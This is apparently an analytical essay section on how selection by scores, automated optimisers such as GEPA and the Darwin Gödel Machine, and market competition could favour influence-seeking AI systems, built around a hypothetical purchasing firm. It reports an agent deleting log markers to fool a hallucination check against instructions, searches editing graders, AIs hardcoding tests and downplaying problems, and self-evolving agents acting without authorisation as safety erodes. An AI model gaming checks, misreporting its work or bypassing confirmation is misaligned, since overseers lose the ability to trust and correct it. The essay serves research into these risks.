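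### What a score rewards

The arithmetic treats control as a trait that happens to correlate with the score. The behavioural selection model, the source of the earlier definition of a cognitive pattern, is meant to explain which patterns will correlate with it. Its follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, presents the model as a causal graph. A pattern's actions affect the score, the score affects whether developers keep the pattern, and a pattern they keep influences what the AI does in deployment, which has further consequences. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to be present in deployment are those whose actions most increase their chance of being selected.

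The post describes three kinds of motivation that fit this prediction, and they aim at different points along the chain.

```
tricks that work  ->  good score  ->  kept and deployed  ->  long-term power
     kludge           [----- fitness-seeker -----]              schemer
```

A kludge is a bundle of separate habits that each happen to raise the score, such as flattering the user or hard-coding the expected answers to a test. A fitness-seeker wants the good score itself, or wants to be selected. A schemer, like Christiano's paperclip policy, wants selection only as a means to another goal. All three behave almost identically in training but may behave very differently afterwards, when new opportunities appear.

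Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking AI seriously should also take other kinds of fitness-seekers seriously. A fitness-seeker might want reward for a whole task or for a single action, or it might want to be the system that does the work after release, which the paper calls a "deployment influence-seeker". The paper also gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers rather than schemers. A schemer has to reason that the score matters only as a means to its long-term goal, and training may remove this extra step because it never improves the score.

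Trained models show some evidence of this kind of behaviour. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely hardcode test cases, train on test sets and play down problems in their own work. The essay describes this misalignment as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, and calls its analysis of where this leads speculative.

The core of the model should also apply to a configuration that engineers edit by hand, because it depends only on whether a pattern's effects help to get it kept. A prompt that brings in exclusive contracts, and so raises savings, causes its own survival in this sense, even though it has no desires.

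The reasons for expecting a fitness-seeker in particular mostly don't apply. Redwood Research's case rests partly on simplicity, since a single goal that is useful in every situation gets strengthened in every situation. In a trained network, that goal can be part of the same weights that drive all the behaviour, but a configuration has no shared weights. The forecaster and the rater can't represent the engineers' monthly ranking, let alone aim at it. Only the planner, or a language model in the message writer, could pursue the score as a goal. The argument about wearing away doesn't apply either, because an unused rule in a settings file stays there until somebody deletes it.

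In most of the purchasing firm, then, the loop probably produces a kludge. The letters propose renewal dates just before the busy season, the auditor's threshold has crept up, and the planner concentrates its orders on suppliers with few other customers. Each change was present when savings rose. According to the follow-up post, kludges are unlikely to generalise to pursuing highly unprecedented strategies competently. If the firm's suppliers merged, for instance, a kludge would not invent a new way of controlling them, whereas a component that sought influence might. The kludge would still give the firm more control than its task needs, which is influence-seeking in the broad sense, but it would be much easier to undo than what Christiano fears.

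### Understanding why a variant won

Engineers, unlike mutation, have reasons for what they try. Christiano discussed what this means for trial and error in a written exchange with Richard Ngo about two years after his post. Ngo objected that systems with a detailed understanding of the world don't need trial and error, because they understand what they are doing. Christiano agreed about the systems, but answered that the people choosing them work by trial and error, picking a system by its results because they do not understand what it is doing.

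If that is right, understanding can partly replace selection. An engineer who can explain why a change will help, and would adopt it regardless of its rank, isn't selecting by score. A modular system makes this easier because a change usually affects one component whose function people can describe.

However, an engineer can understand why she made a change without understanding why it worked better than the alternatives. Suppose she rewrites the letters to be friendlier, and the new version saves more than the other nineteen. It saves more because the friendlier letters tend to suggest a standing order, which suppliers accept and then come to depend on. She believes it saves more because suppliers like polite customers, so she has no reason to look at the contracts.

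She could find out by reading a sample of the letters and working out which agreements produced the savings. The firm needs to do this only for the winner, so that means one investigation a month instead of twenty. That seems manageable, and it would catch crude cases. It would be less likely to catch a drift spread over many winners, where each contributes a fifth of a standard deviation and has a plausible explanation. To catch that, the engineers would have to compare the current configuration with the one from three years ago.

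### Rejecting the winner

Engineers can also reject the best-scoring variant if they dislike how it gets its score. Whether this helps depends on what they do next, as a calculation in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows. Suppose developers have a list of ideas for training an AI, 90% of which produce a misaligned one. They also have a test that passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 AIs, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every AI that fails and start again with another idea, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

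If they instead train the AI to pass the test, the chance is probably only 10%, the same as with no test. The example assumes that a misaligned AI needs only a slight change to pass, and that training will make that change before it makes the AI aligned.

Engineers benefit from testing if they discard a configuration that gains too much control and return to an independent design. But I would guess that they more often patch the configuration by rewording the clause that the auditor flagged, then resubmit it. If each patch has a 10% chance of getting past the auditor without removing the underlying problem, the chance that at least one of ten patches does so is about 65%.

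The post concedes that a weaker test and fewer good candidates would spoil the result. If only 1% of AIs are aligned, and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter added that the ideas on such a list probably succeed or fail together, so trying another helps less. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, disputes the sharp line between testing and training. It argues that very few measures have exactly zero correlation with alignment, so an ordinary training objective already contains many partial tests, and developers have to decide which to train on and which to hold back. For the purchasing firm, this would mean keeping some measure of supplier dependence out of the monthly ranking and using it only to decide whether to abandon a design.

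*Fitness-Seekers* warns that developers who keep removing the misbehaviour they notice may be left with misbehaviour they do not notice. An AI that wants reward might reveal this by accepting a sincere offer of control over its own reward, but a deployment influence-seeker would decline because accepting could get it removed from deployment. Rejection can have a similar effect on configurations that do no such reasoning. If engineers drop every version that draws complaints from suppliers, they will keep both versions that gain little control and versions whose suppliers are too dependent to complain.

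### Slow feedback

Ngo's other objection to Christiano was that almost all human optimisation comes from deliberate design combined with trial and error over days or weeks. Trial and error over a year or more, he argued, is so slow that it contributes very little. He also distinguished the easily obtained feedback that developers use to train an AI from the feedback, harder to obtain, that they use to decide whether to deploy or withdraw it. Deployment feedback can cover long periods and draw on far more expertise, he said, and an AI that never trained on it has had little chance to learn to manipulate it.

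The arithmetic supports him on long-term effects. If the firm judged configurations only by their results after a full year, it would complete three rounds in three years, and control over suppliers would shift by 0.56 standard deviations instead of 6.7.

Christiano expected the gap between the two kinds of feedback to be smaller than Ngo did. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans, and could train models to predict the expensive feedback and then use the predictions. He also noted that going from one second to one month covers about six orders of magnitude, while going from one month to two years adds only about one more. Still, he gave close to 50/50 odds that long-term consequences would be too expensive to train on.

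For the purchasing firm, much depends on how soon control over suppliers brings a benefit. A supplier that has come to depend on the firm may accept a price cut within weeks, so the monthly loop comes close to the fast trial and error that Ngo considers powerful. Long-term control can build up even if the loop measures only a short-term score, as long as that score rises with control. Christiano made a similar point about companies, whose long-term aims of making money and surviving are continuous with short-term figures they can easily measure.

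Slow feedback also delays the engineers' discovery of problems. If the harm from dependent suppliers becomes visible only at an annual review, the loop will already have run twelve times and moved control by 2.2 standard deviations. The review works as a check only if the firm is willing to undo a whole year of changes and give up savings already built into its budget.

In the same exchange, Christiano said that A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions to different users and keeps the better one, comes much closer to steering the future than a news feed that polarises its readers by accident. Scaling it up to more users and longer periods would push the world towards whatever the company selects for. But he accepted Ngo's point that A/B testing cannot steer the very long term by itself. That would require something inside the system to generalise from the short periods over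 which people tested it to much longer ones.

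## What happens when programs do the redesigning

The purchasing firm's engineers could automate their redesign loop with an optimiser, a program that proposes configurations, tests them and keeps the ones that score better. Such programs became useful once language models could write the configurations. Many of them leave the components' weights unchanged and alter the text and code around the components, such as prompts, tools, stored notes and the order of the steps. The firm's system would still have separate parts joined by interfaces, but the optimiser would keep or reject each change to a part based on the whole system's score.

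### Rewriting prompts from written reflections

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimiser of this kind that several later papers have tested. It works on any system that contains one or more prompted language models, called modules in the paper. Each module has a prompt, a set of weights and fixed formats for its input and output, and ordinary code controls when each module runs. GEPA looks for the prompts with the highest expected final score and keeps everything else fixed.

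Suppose the firm now runs its rater, planner and message writer on prompted language models, and has a simulator that replays past weeks of trading. GEPA would improve the system like this:

1. It splits the weeks into a feedback set, which it learns from, and a validation set, on which it compares candidates. It scores the original system on every validation week.
2. It picks a candidate from the pool and one module to change, taking the modules in turn.
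3. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback weeks. It records what the module received, reasoned and passed on, together with the final score and any written comments, such as an error message or a broken rule.
4. A language model reads the module's prompt, the record and the score, works out which instructions led to the failures, and writes a new prompt.
5. GEPA runs the changed system on the same batch. If the average score has risen, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation week.
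6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average.

To pick a candidate in step 2, GEPA looks at the validation weeks one at a time. It considers only candidates that have the best score in at least one week, drops any that another candidate dominates, and draws from the rest in proportion to the number of weeks they lead. With three invented candidates, the draw would look like this:

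| Candidate | Ordinary week | Supplier strike | Heatwave | Average | Chance that GEPA builds on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 2/3 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 1/3 |
| C | 75 | 65 | 55 | 65 | 0 |

Candidate C has the best average, so GEPA would return it if the search stopped here, but it gets no descendants because it leads in no week. This rule keeps unusual strategies in the search. When Agrawal and colleagues always built on the best candidate instead, the average gain over four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1. The rule also lets the firm's search keep building on a configuration that excels only during strikes, perhaps because its suppliers have promised to serve nobody else, even though its average is mediocre.

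In the earlier comparison with gradient training, the engineers' monthly choices carried too little information to build an intricate strategy from scratch. GEPA's accept-or-reject decisions also carry little information, but its written reflections add more, because the model that writes the new prompts reads whole records of what went wrong. In one question-answering system, the model turned a one-line instruction into a page of lessons, including one to search for the population of the whole Madeira archipelago if the first document covered only a small parish. No engineer had to supply those lessons, so the loop no longer depends on people for its detailed ideas.

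### How much the optimisers gain

On six tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA raised the average score from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning on the model's weights reached 48.9, though it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. It used 24,000 runs per task, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2.

Later results are less consistent. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a gain of 5.6 points on a mathematics test with a DeepSeek model, but from a single optimisation run, which cannot show how stable the method is. *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows* (2026) reports GEPA runs on five random splits of an abstract-screening task. In one comparison, recall rose by 0.042 (standard deviation 0.039)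 and precision fell by 0.028 (standard deviation 0.051). In *AdaGEPA* (2026), GEPA added about three points when it started from an already strong prompt.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to search for an instruction that would make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions in the same cases as human respondents did. With a budget of about 8,000 scored calls, GEPA never found a better instruction than the original. It therefore left the system unchanged and can't have selected for anything harmful.

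Prompts optimised on one model don't always help another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. But *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that prompts GEPA had tuned on DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than hand-written ones on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Agents that redesign agents

GEPA changes a system's prompts but not its overall design. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) had a language model write whole agents, which are programs that call a model, often several times, to carry out a task. The designing model, which never changes, reads an archive of earlier agents, describes a new one, writes its code and revises it twice to make sure the agent is novel. It then tests the agent on validation data and tries up to five times to fix any errors.

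In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the agent redesign itself. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving the rewrite will help. The Darwin version tests each rewrite instead. It starts from a simple coding agent that uses a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the search picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and edits its code to add it. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, so the search selects directly for the ability to produce descendants.

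After 80 iterations, the best success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on a sample of SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose between them. A version with a fixed designer improved early and then stalled. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a loop that kept only each round's winner would have discarded them.

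The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. At that pace, the purchasing firm's 720 variants would take 18 weeks instead of three years, if a simulator could score them without the month-long wait for each result.

People wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's procedure for deciding what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made that procedure editable too. The median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 on predicting whether conferences would accept papers, partly because the first agent could not produce answers in the required format. It rose from 0.06 to 0.37 on designing reward functions for a simulated robot. The older system scored 0.59 and 0.35 when people adapted it to these tasks by hand, and the differences between the two systems were not statistically significant. The underlying models and the tests stayed fixed.

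The highest reported scores come from searches that use newer models. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists one system at 78.3% on a subset of SWE-bench and 93.3% on Polyglot. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), in which the redesigning agent compares how several agents handled the same task, reports 96.9% on Polyglot after moving its evolved code to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results cannot be compared directly with the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because a stronger model would score higher even without redesign.

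*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a self-evolving agent partly by the absence of step-by-step human approval. Designers can set limits on the search, but the loop then runs by itself. The purchasing firm would have to deliberately stop the loop to carry out the check suggested earlier, in which someone reads the winning configuration's letters to find out why it won.

### Is this end-to-end optimisation?

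*Meta-Harness* (2026) describes an "end-to-end search" over harnesses, the code that determines what a fixed language model stores, retrieves and sees. By Glasmachers's definition, neither Meta-Harness nor GEPA does end-to-end learning, because neither adjusts the system by gradients. GEPA also changes only one module at a time. But separate scoring protected the firm by keeping its profit out of the rater's training, and that protection didn't depend on gradients.

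GEPA can let profit influence the rater again. Suppose the firm scores GEPA's candidates on profit, and a rewritten prompt tells the rater to prefer suppliers that do most of their business with the firm. GEPA would keep that prompt because, as in the earlier example, inflating the small supplier's grade raises profit. The reflection model might even propose the prompt to raise profit, since the record it reads shows that the small supplier accepted price cuts. The model works out which module was responsible for the final result, a step Agrawal and colleagues call "implicit credit assignment". The rater would be credited for the profit even though its interface had not changed. To prevent this, the firm could run GEPA on the rater alone and score it on accuracy.

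Two differences from gradient training remain. Because the weights stay frozen, the optimiser can't train a new goal into a component, although a prompt can still give it one or bring out behaviour it already had. The changes are also in text or code that people can read, so an instruction to favour dependent suppliers would appear in plain English in the rater's prompt. *SePO* (2026) shows how visible selection can be. Its archive rejected prompts that scored below their parents, and the evolved prompt for its prompt-writing agent included warnings against overwriting behaviour that already worked. Christiano's concession rested on human understanding, so a search over text keeps some of the benefit that would be lost by training the whole system with gradients.

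Readable text can still have effects that nobody would expect. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score so that GEPA looked for harmless-seeming additions that made GPT-5 Mini worse at mathematics. The resulting prompt mentioned that honey never spoils, gave the length of the Nile and noted that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. A person checking the firm's prompts would catch an explicit instruction to tie suppliers down, but could easily miss wording that had the same effect without any apparent connection to it.

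Global search over text therefore resembles end-to-end training in what it selects for, but not in how it changes the system. The difference is smaller for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can rewrite the interfaces inside its own code, and it nearly disappears in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026), which trains a model's weights along with the code around it.

### Gaming the score

The clearest case of score gaming comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. With very long inputs, Claude sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as plain text instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues ran 150 iterations to find an agent that avoided this. Real tool calls left markers in the log, and a checking function searched the model's own text for imitations of them.

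One agent reduced the problem somewhat and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another reached the perfect score after two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them. Without markers to copy, Claude could keep inventing results without triggering the check. The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents because gaming was more frequent when the agents could read it. Hiding it reduced the gaming but did not prevent it.

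Other searches have produced similar failures. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), one search could read the grader's raw error messages and accepted any change that did not reduce the share of working programs. It reached a perfect score on 30 secure-coding tasks, up from 46.7 for the starting system, but the code was not secure. *Harmony Harness* adds that a harness with write access to the files that score it can edit the grader.

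*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used the code-evolving system AlphaEvolve, describes score gaming as a frequent failure. One user's search created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Such tricks still appeared after another AI program had looked for common loopholes in advance.

The same methods can improve safety if safety is part of the score. *SecureForge* (2026) found that GEPA reduced vulnerabilities in generated code significantly more than a rival optimiser did.

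Gaming a score is different from seeking influence. The agent that deleted the markers got a score it had not earned, but it did not gain money, access or power over anyone outside the test. Editing a grader comes closer to influence-seeking, because it takes a decision away from the people who set the test. Even then, the agent controls only the grading unless it uses its undeserved place in the archive to gain more.

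Influence-seeking also doesn't require gaming the score. If the purchasing firm gains control over its suppliers and they cut their prices, the savings are real, so the firm could close every loophole in its scoring and still select for control over suppliers.

### Safety that nobody scored

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) studies what happens to safety as agents change to perform better. It looks at agents that retrain their own weights and at agents that instead change their memory, tools or workflow.

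| What changed | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A coding agent collected strategies over three rounds of SWE-bench problems | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | Agents on eight models could make a tool for a harmless task, then faced a similar task with a security risk | Unsafe behaviour in 65.5% of cases on average |
| Workflow | An optimiser called AFlow redesigned a coding workflow over 20 rounds | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

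The workflow test is the closest to the purchasing firm's loop, because AFlow compared versions of a system by a coding score and people then used the winner. The winning workflow wrote three solutions, then combined them or chose between them in a final step that looks harmless but tended to favour more detailed solutions. When the request was for malicious code, this step rejected a version that only printed messages and chose one that actually communicated with an attacker's server. AFlow had selected a feature that helped with ordinary coding but did damage when the request was malicious, just as a friendlier letter might raise the firm's savings by making suppliers dependent. Adding a safety instruction to the final step brought refusals back up to only 13.1%.

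The workflow result comes from one optimised workflow on one model, which refused fewer than half of the harmful requests at the start. The tool figure is a rate of unsafe behaviour, not a decline from an earlier rate.

The memory results come from learning during use rather than from choosing between complete configurations. In one simulation, an assistant's safety held steady for about 50 rounds of customer service. The assistant then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Telling the coding agent in the table to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still well below the original level.

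*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found a similar decline even though every stored experience came from a harmless task. Soon after the agents began to learn, attacks on them succeeded much more often, and no model returned to its original level of safety.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) paired personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. In the main comparison, the changing assistants had 316 safety failures in 720 tests and the fixed ones had none. However, the researchers searched for tests that the changing assistant would fail and the fixed one would pass, so this result cannot show how common such failures are. Across all the tests generated during the search, the changing assistants failed in 32% of attempts and the fixed ones in 24%. This comparison is fairer,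 but the search for failures shaped those tests too.

The category of failure closest to influence-seeking in these experiments was "guardrail erosion", in which the assistants treated lessons about urgency or completeness as permission to act without asking for confirmation or authorisation. They took decisions that belonged to people, but the study does not show them using any of those decisions to gain further control.

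### What an experiment on influence would need

None of these studies reports an agent that gathered resources or built up lasting control over people. Zhang and colleagues also report finding no harmful or malicious behaviour in the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents. This is only weak evidence that such searches don't select for influence, because most of the tasks offered no influence to gain. A coding problem ends when the program passes its tests, and an agent would not score higher by owning more servers or having more customers depend on it.

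An optimiser can select for influence only if influence improves a candidate's score in the environment where it is tested. If suppliers' prices are fixed in the purchasing firm's simulator, making suppliers dependent will save no money, and GEPA will not select for prompts that do so. If the firm makes the simulator more realistic, so that dependent suppliers accept lower prices, the same search can begin to select for those prompts. The more realistic simulator would probably also give the firm a better purchasing system, so its engineers have good reason to build it.

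The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that existing evidence does not establish how often agents drift into unsafe behaviour when nobody attacks them. It argues that a proper test would use harmless candidates, measure safety the same way throughout, and record which candidates the search selected and rejected.

For the purchasing firm, such a test could run GEPA in the realistic simulator with savings as the score, and measure supplier dependence separately after every round. A second search would accept new prompts at random. If dependence rose only in the first search, selection would be the likely cause. If it rose equally in both, the language model that writes the prompts would be the more likely cause.

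## Selection among deployed configurations

Even if the purchasing firm stopped redesigning its system, selection could continue in the market. Suppose many automated purchasing firms compete to supply several thousand shops. Shops renew the contracts that save them money and cancel the rest, and struggling firms license or imitate the configurations of growing firms. A configuration that wins more work also collects more delivery records and letters, which its makers can use to train the next version of its components. After some years, a few configurations will probably handle most of the orders, even though nobody tested them side by side or picked a winner.

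Carl Shulman was referring to this kind of selection when he wrote, in a comment on Christiano's post, that "systems that try to increase in power and numbers tend to do so". People therefore have to remove such systems if they don't want them to spread.

### How fast a configuration spreads

Biologists use the replicator rule to describe how a variant's share of a population changes. The rule is easiest to state in odds. If a configuration serves a share *p* of the shops, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the number of shops it serves grows by a factor *a* each month, and the number served by all other configurations grows by a factor *b*, its odds multiply by *a*/*b*. We can write this ratio as 1 + *s*, where *s* is the configuration's monthly advantage.

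```
odds next month         =  (1 + s) x odds this month
months from 1% to half  =  ln(99) / ln(1 + s)
```

A share of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and half the market means odds of 1 to 1, so the odds have to grow 99-fold.

| Monthly advantage | Months from 1% to 10% | Months from 1% to half | Months from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 241 | 462 | 924 |
| 5% | 49 | 94 | 188 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 | 50 |

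Growth is hard to notice at first. With a 5% advantage, a configuration that starts at 1% of the market has only 1.8% after a year.

A configuration can also gain an advantage by being awkward to remove. Suppose every configuration wins new shops at 3% of its size each month. Ordinary configurations also lose 3% of their shops each month, but one that is awkward to remove loses only 1%. Its advantage of 2% a month would take it to half the market in about 19 years, even if it saved shops no more than the others did.

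The rule assumes a market large enough for luck to average out. A configuration that only one firm uses can disappear because that firm loses a lawsuit. In a standard model from population genetics, each copy leaves a random number of copies, with an average of 1 + *s*. A single copy with a 5% advantage (*s* = 0.05) then has about a 9% chance of avoiding extinction, and one with a 20% advantage has about a 31% chance. Most useful variants would vanish early, but a trait that many firms discover independently has many chances to spread.

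The advantage can also change as the configuration spreads. More data may improve its forecasts and increase *s*. Exclusive contracts could raise or lower *s*, since each one leaves fewer suppliers for the firm to sign but also fewer for its rivals to buy from.

### Spread between firms and change within them

The replicator rule treats each configuration as fixed, but firms keep changing their systems, so average control over suppliers can rise even if no firm gains customers from it. George Price's 1970 equation separates the change due to differences in growth from the change within systems. The change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and growth, plus the average of growth times the change within each system, with both terms divided by average growth.

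```
change in average z  =  Cov(w, z) / W  +  E(w x dz) / W
                        spread between    change within
                        systems           systems
```

For the purchasing firms, *z* is the percentage of a firm's suppliers that depend on it, and *dz* is the change in that percentage over a year. A firm's growth, *w*, is the number of shops it serves next year divided by the number this year. *W* is the average of *w*, and E means an average over firms.

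| Firm | Dependent suppliers | Shops this year | Shops next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 20% | 100 | 90 |
| C | 30% | 100 | 110 |
| D | 40% | 100 | 120 |

Average dependence, weighted by shops, starts at 25%. The covariance term is 1.75 points, so if nothing changes inside the firms, the average rises to 26.75%. If each firm's redesign loop also adds two points, the average reaches 28.75%, and more than half of the rise comes from changes inside the firms. If inspectors instead make each firm cut its dependence by three points, the average falls to 23.75%, even though the firms with the most dependent suppliers still gain customers.

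The redesign loops that engineers and optimisers run inside a firm affect only the second term. If we applied the equation again within one firm, treating its twenty monthly configurations as the population, that firm's redesign loop would appear as a separate covariance.

Price's equation is an accounting identity, so it holds whatever causes the change. Firm D may be growing only because its forecasts are excellent, and not because suppliers depend on it. Finding out would require comparing firms that forecast equally well but differ in how many suppliers depend on them. The remedy depends on why dependence spreads. If it spreads because it wins customers, regulators have to change what wins customers. If it comes mostly from redesign inside the firms, regulators have to change how the firms choose between versions.

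### Companies cannot copy themselves, but software can

There is good reason to doubt that competition between companies selects very strongly. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on markets and learning algorithms, points out that companies vary and go bankrupt but cannot replicate themselves. A new division may not inherit what made its parent successful. If companies could copy themselves, the essay argues, every business today might descend from one hyper-efficient company of fifty years ago. Instead, efficient and inefficient companies coexist for decades, and, new technology aside, the average company seems little more efficient than its predecessors.

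The essay contrasts companies with software, which people can copy exactly and then improve. An automated purchasing firm is much closer to software. Its prompts, thresholds, model weights and connecting code are files, so another firm could run the same configuration within hours. Automation therefore removes much of what has kept selection among companies weak. Trade secrets and licences still slow copying, and a rival that sees only a firm's prices may imitate the wrong thing.

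Modular design makes it easy to copy a single component. A rival can license the message writer without the planner or the auditor, so a message writer may spread through hundreds of different systems. Selection will then favour a message writer that binds suppliers to each firm that uses it, alongside almost any planner, over one that succeeds only in a rare combination. Firms may also copy a component that gains control without copying the auditor that restrained it.

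Survival still carries little information about individual decisions. The essay gives the example of a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. That is one bit of information about millions or billions of decisions on staff, premises and advertising. Anyone trying to learn which decisions helped would have to compare many companies, which is slow and very expensive. The purchasing firms learn somewhat more from renewals and cancellations, but a shop that cancels rarely knows which component caused the problem.

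This crude feedback has the advantage of coming from actual results over a long period. In the essay's terms, a slow outer process corrects a faster inner one that may be aiming at the wrong target. But the correction may make influence-seeking worse. A monthly redesign loop will reject exclusive contracts that pay off only in their second year, but a firm that signed them anyway, perhaps because its founder liked them, may be the one that grows in years two and three. Christiano and Ngo disagreed about whether developers could afford to train AI on consequences that take a year or more to appear. A market selects on those consequences even if no one measures them, though very slowly.

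### Does selection favour selfish systems?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection favours selfish AI systems. He reasoned that evolution tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition leaves people little freedom to choose safer systems. In his view, AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection.

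He uses "selfish" in a biologist's sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the system intends it. A lion that kills another male's cubs spreads its own genes without knowing about genes. Similarly, an AI that takes over a job and leaves someone unemployed may count as selfish even if it has no concept of a human being.

Several traits could help an AI spread. One is being useful, and another is appearing useful to an owner who can't tell the difference. An AI that people find hard to switch off will outlast one they can remove easily, and an AI with more resources will usually do better at its task. Weak constraints also help, because a system whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding system can, plus some profitable things that are illegal.

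Hendrycks also considers whether evolution might make AI cooperative, as it has made many animals. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours that may later repay them, but people will have little to offer in return once AI can do everything better. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and an AI's closest relatives are other AIs. Cooperation within groups often goes with hostility between them. So these mechanisms might make AIs help each other but not people.

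The argument counts any behaviour that helps a system spread at somebody's expense as selfish, so its first claim, that selfish systems spread, is unsurprising. The more important claim, that the fittest systems will be harmful, depends on what makes people adopt them. A forecaster spreads by being accurate and cheap, which gives it no control over anyone. Of the purchasing firm's five components, only the planner, the message writer and perhaps the auditor, if it becomes popular because it rarely blocks anything, have much scope for the traits on Hendrycks's list.

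Pan's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (2026), offers some experimental evidence from Machiavelli, a set of text-based adventure games that reward players for reaching goals. Labels on more than half a million scenes record harms such as deception and the use of power. Agents that Pan and his co-authors trained to maximise reward were less moral and less averse to power than an agent that chose at random, but simple measures improved their behaviour. In one game, a language model recognised that killing a character would earn it an achievement, and declined because its prompt told it to act ethically. The behaviour of the reward-trained agents fits Hendrycks's view that rewarding success can encourage power-seeking. But the games come from fiction, which may reward ruthlessness more often than everyday tasks such as buying groceries do, and the agents learned from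 reward instead of competing for customers.

### Pressure that no single system carries

Hendrycks's argument is about which systems survive, while Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, examines processes that continue regardless of which systems carry them out. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explained that roles and market structure, such as the presence of monopolies, account for the outcome of such a process better than particular firms' choices do.

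Critch's main example is a story he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that makes management decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, so quickly that regulators and even their own boards can't follow what they are doing. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but the companies eventually use up farmland, drinking water and other things people need to live. Two other versions end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In the other, the banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries with strict rules relax them as business moves elsewhere.

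Critch explains this by describing competitive pressure as a control loop, something like a thermostat. The pressure removes slow production methods and keeps fast ones, regardless of which jobs software takes over first. Suppose firm D in the purchasing market gives up its exclusive contracts. Its prices rise, its shops move to firm C, and the suppliers it released sign with C because C now has the orders. Although D has reformed completely, suppliers across the market may be as dependent as before.

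Christiano objected in the comments that a company whose AI serves its owners could also automate fully, join the same network of trades and produce about as efficiently as any other. He asked where such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If serving the owners doesn't put a company at a competitive disadvantage, competitive pressure alone can't explain why the owners lose control. Another commenter wanted a study of one such process, with evidence that it exists. Critch's stories make the idea clear but don't provide that evidence.

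In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. They say the economy serves people fairly well partly because it needs them. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and workers can spend less. Strikes and boycotts also lose their force, because employers can replace strikers with AI and consumers account for less of the demand.

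Companies face pressure to replace people with AI even if nobody likes the result. Those that insist on close human oversight may become uncompetitive, AI is much easier to copy than human expertise, and employment law doesn't apply to software. Kulveit and colleagues add that expecting automation can help bring it about, because people stop training for jobs they think will disappear.

This partly answers Christiano. An obedient company may serve its shareholders perfectly while everyone who worked for a living loses influence. It is less clear whether the shareholders would keep their own influence. Kulveit and colleagues doubt it, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee. But Christiano's question assumes systems that would not exploit this lack of oversight.

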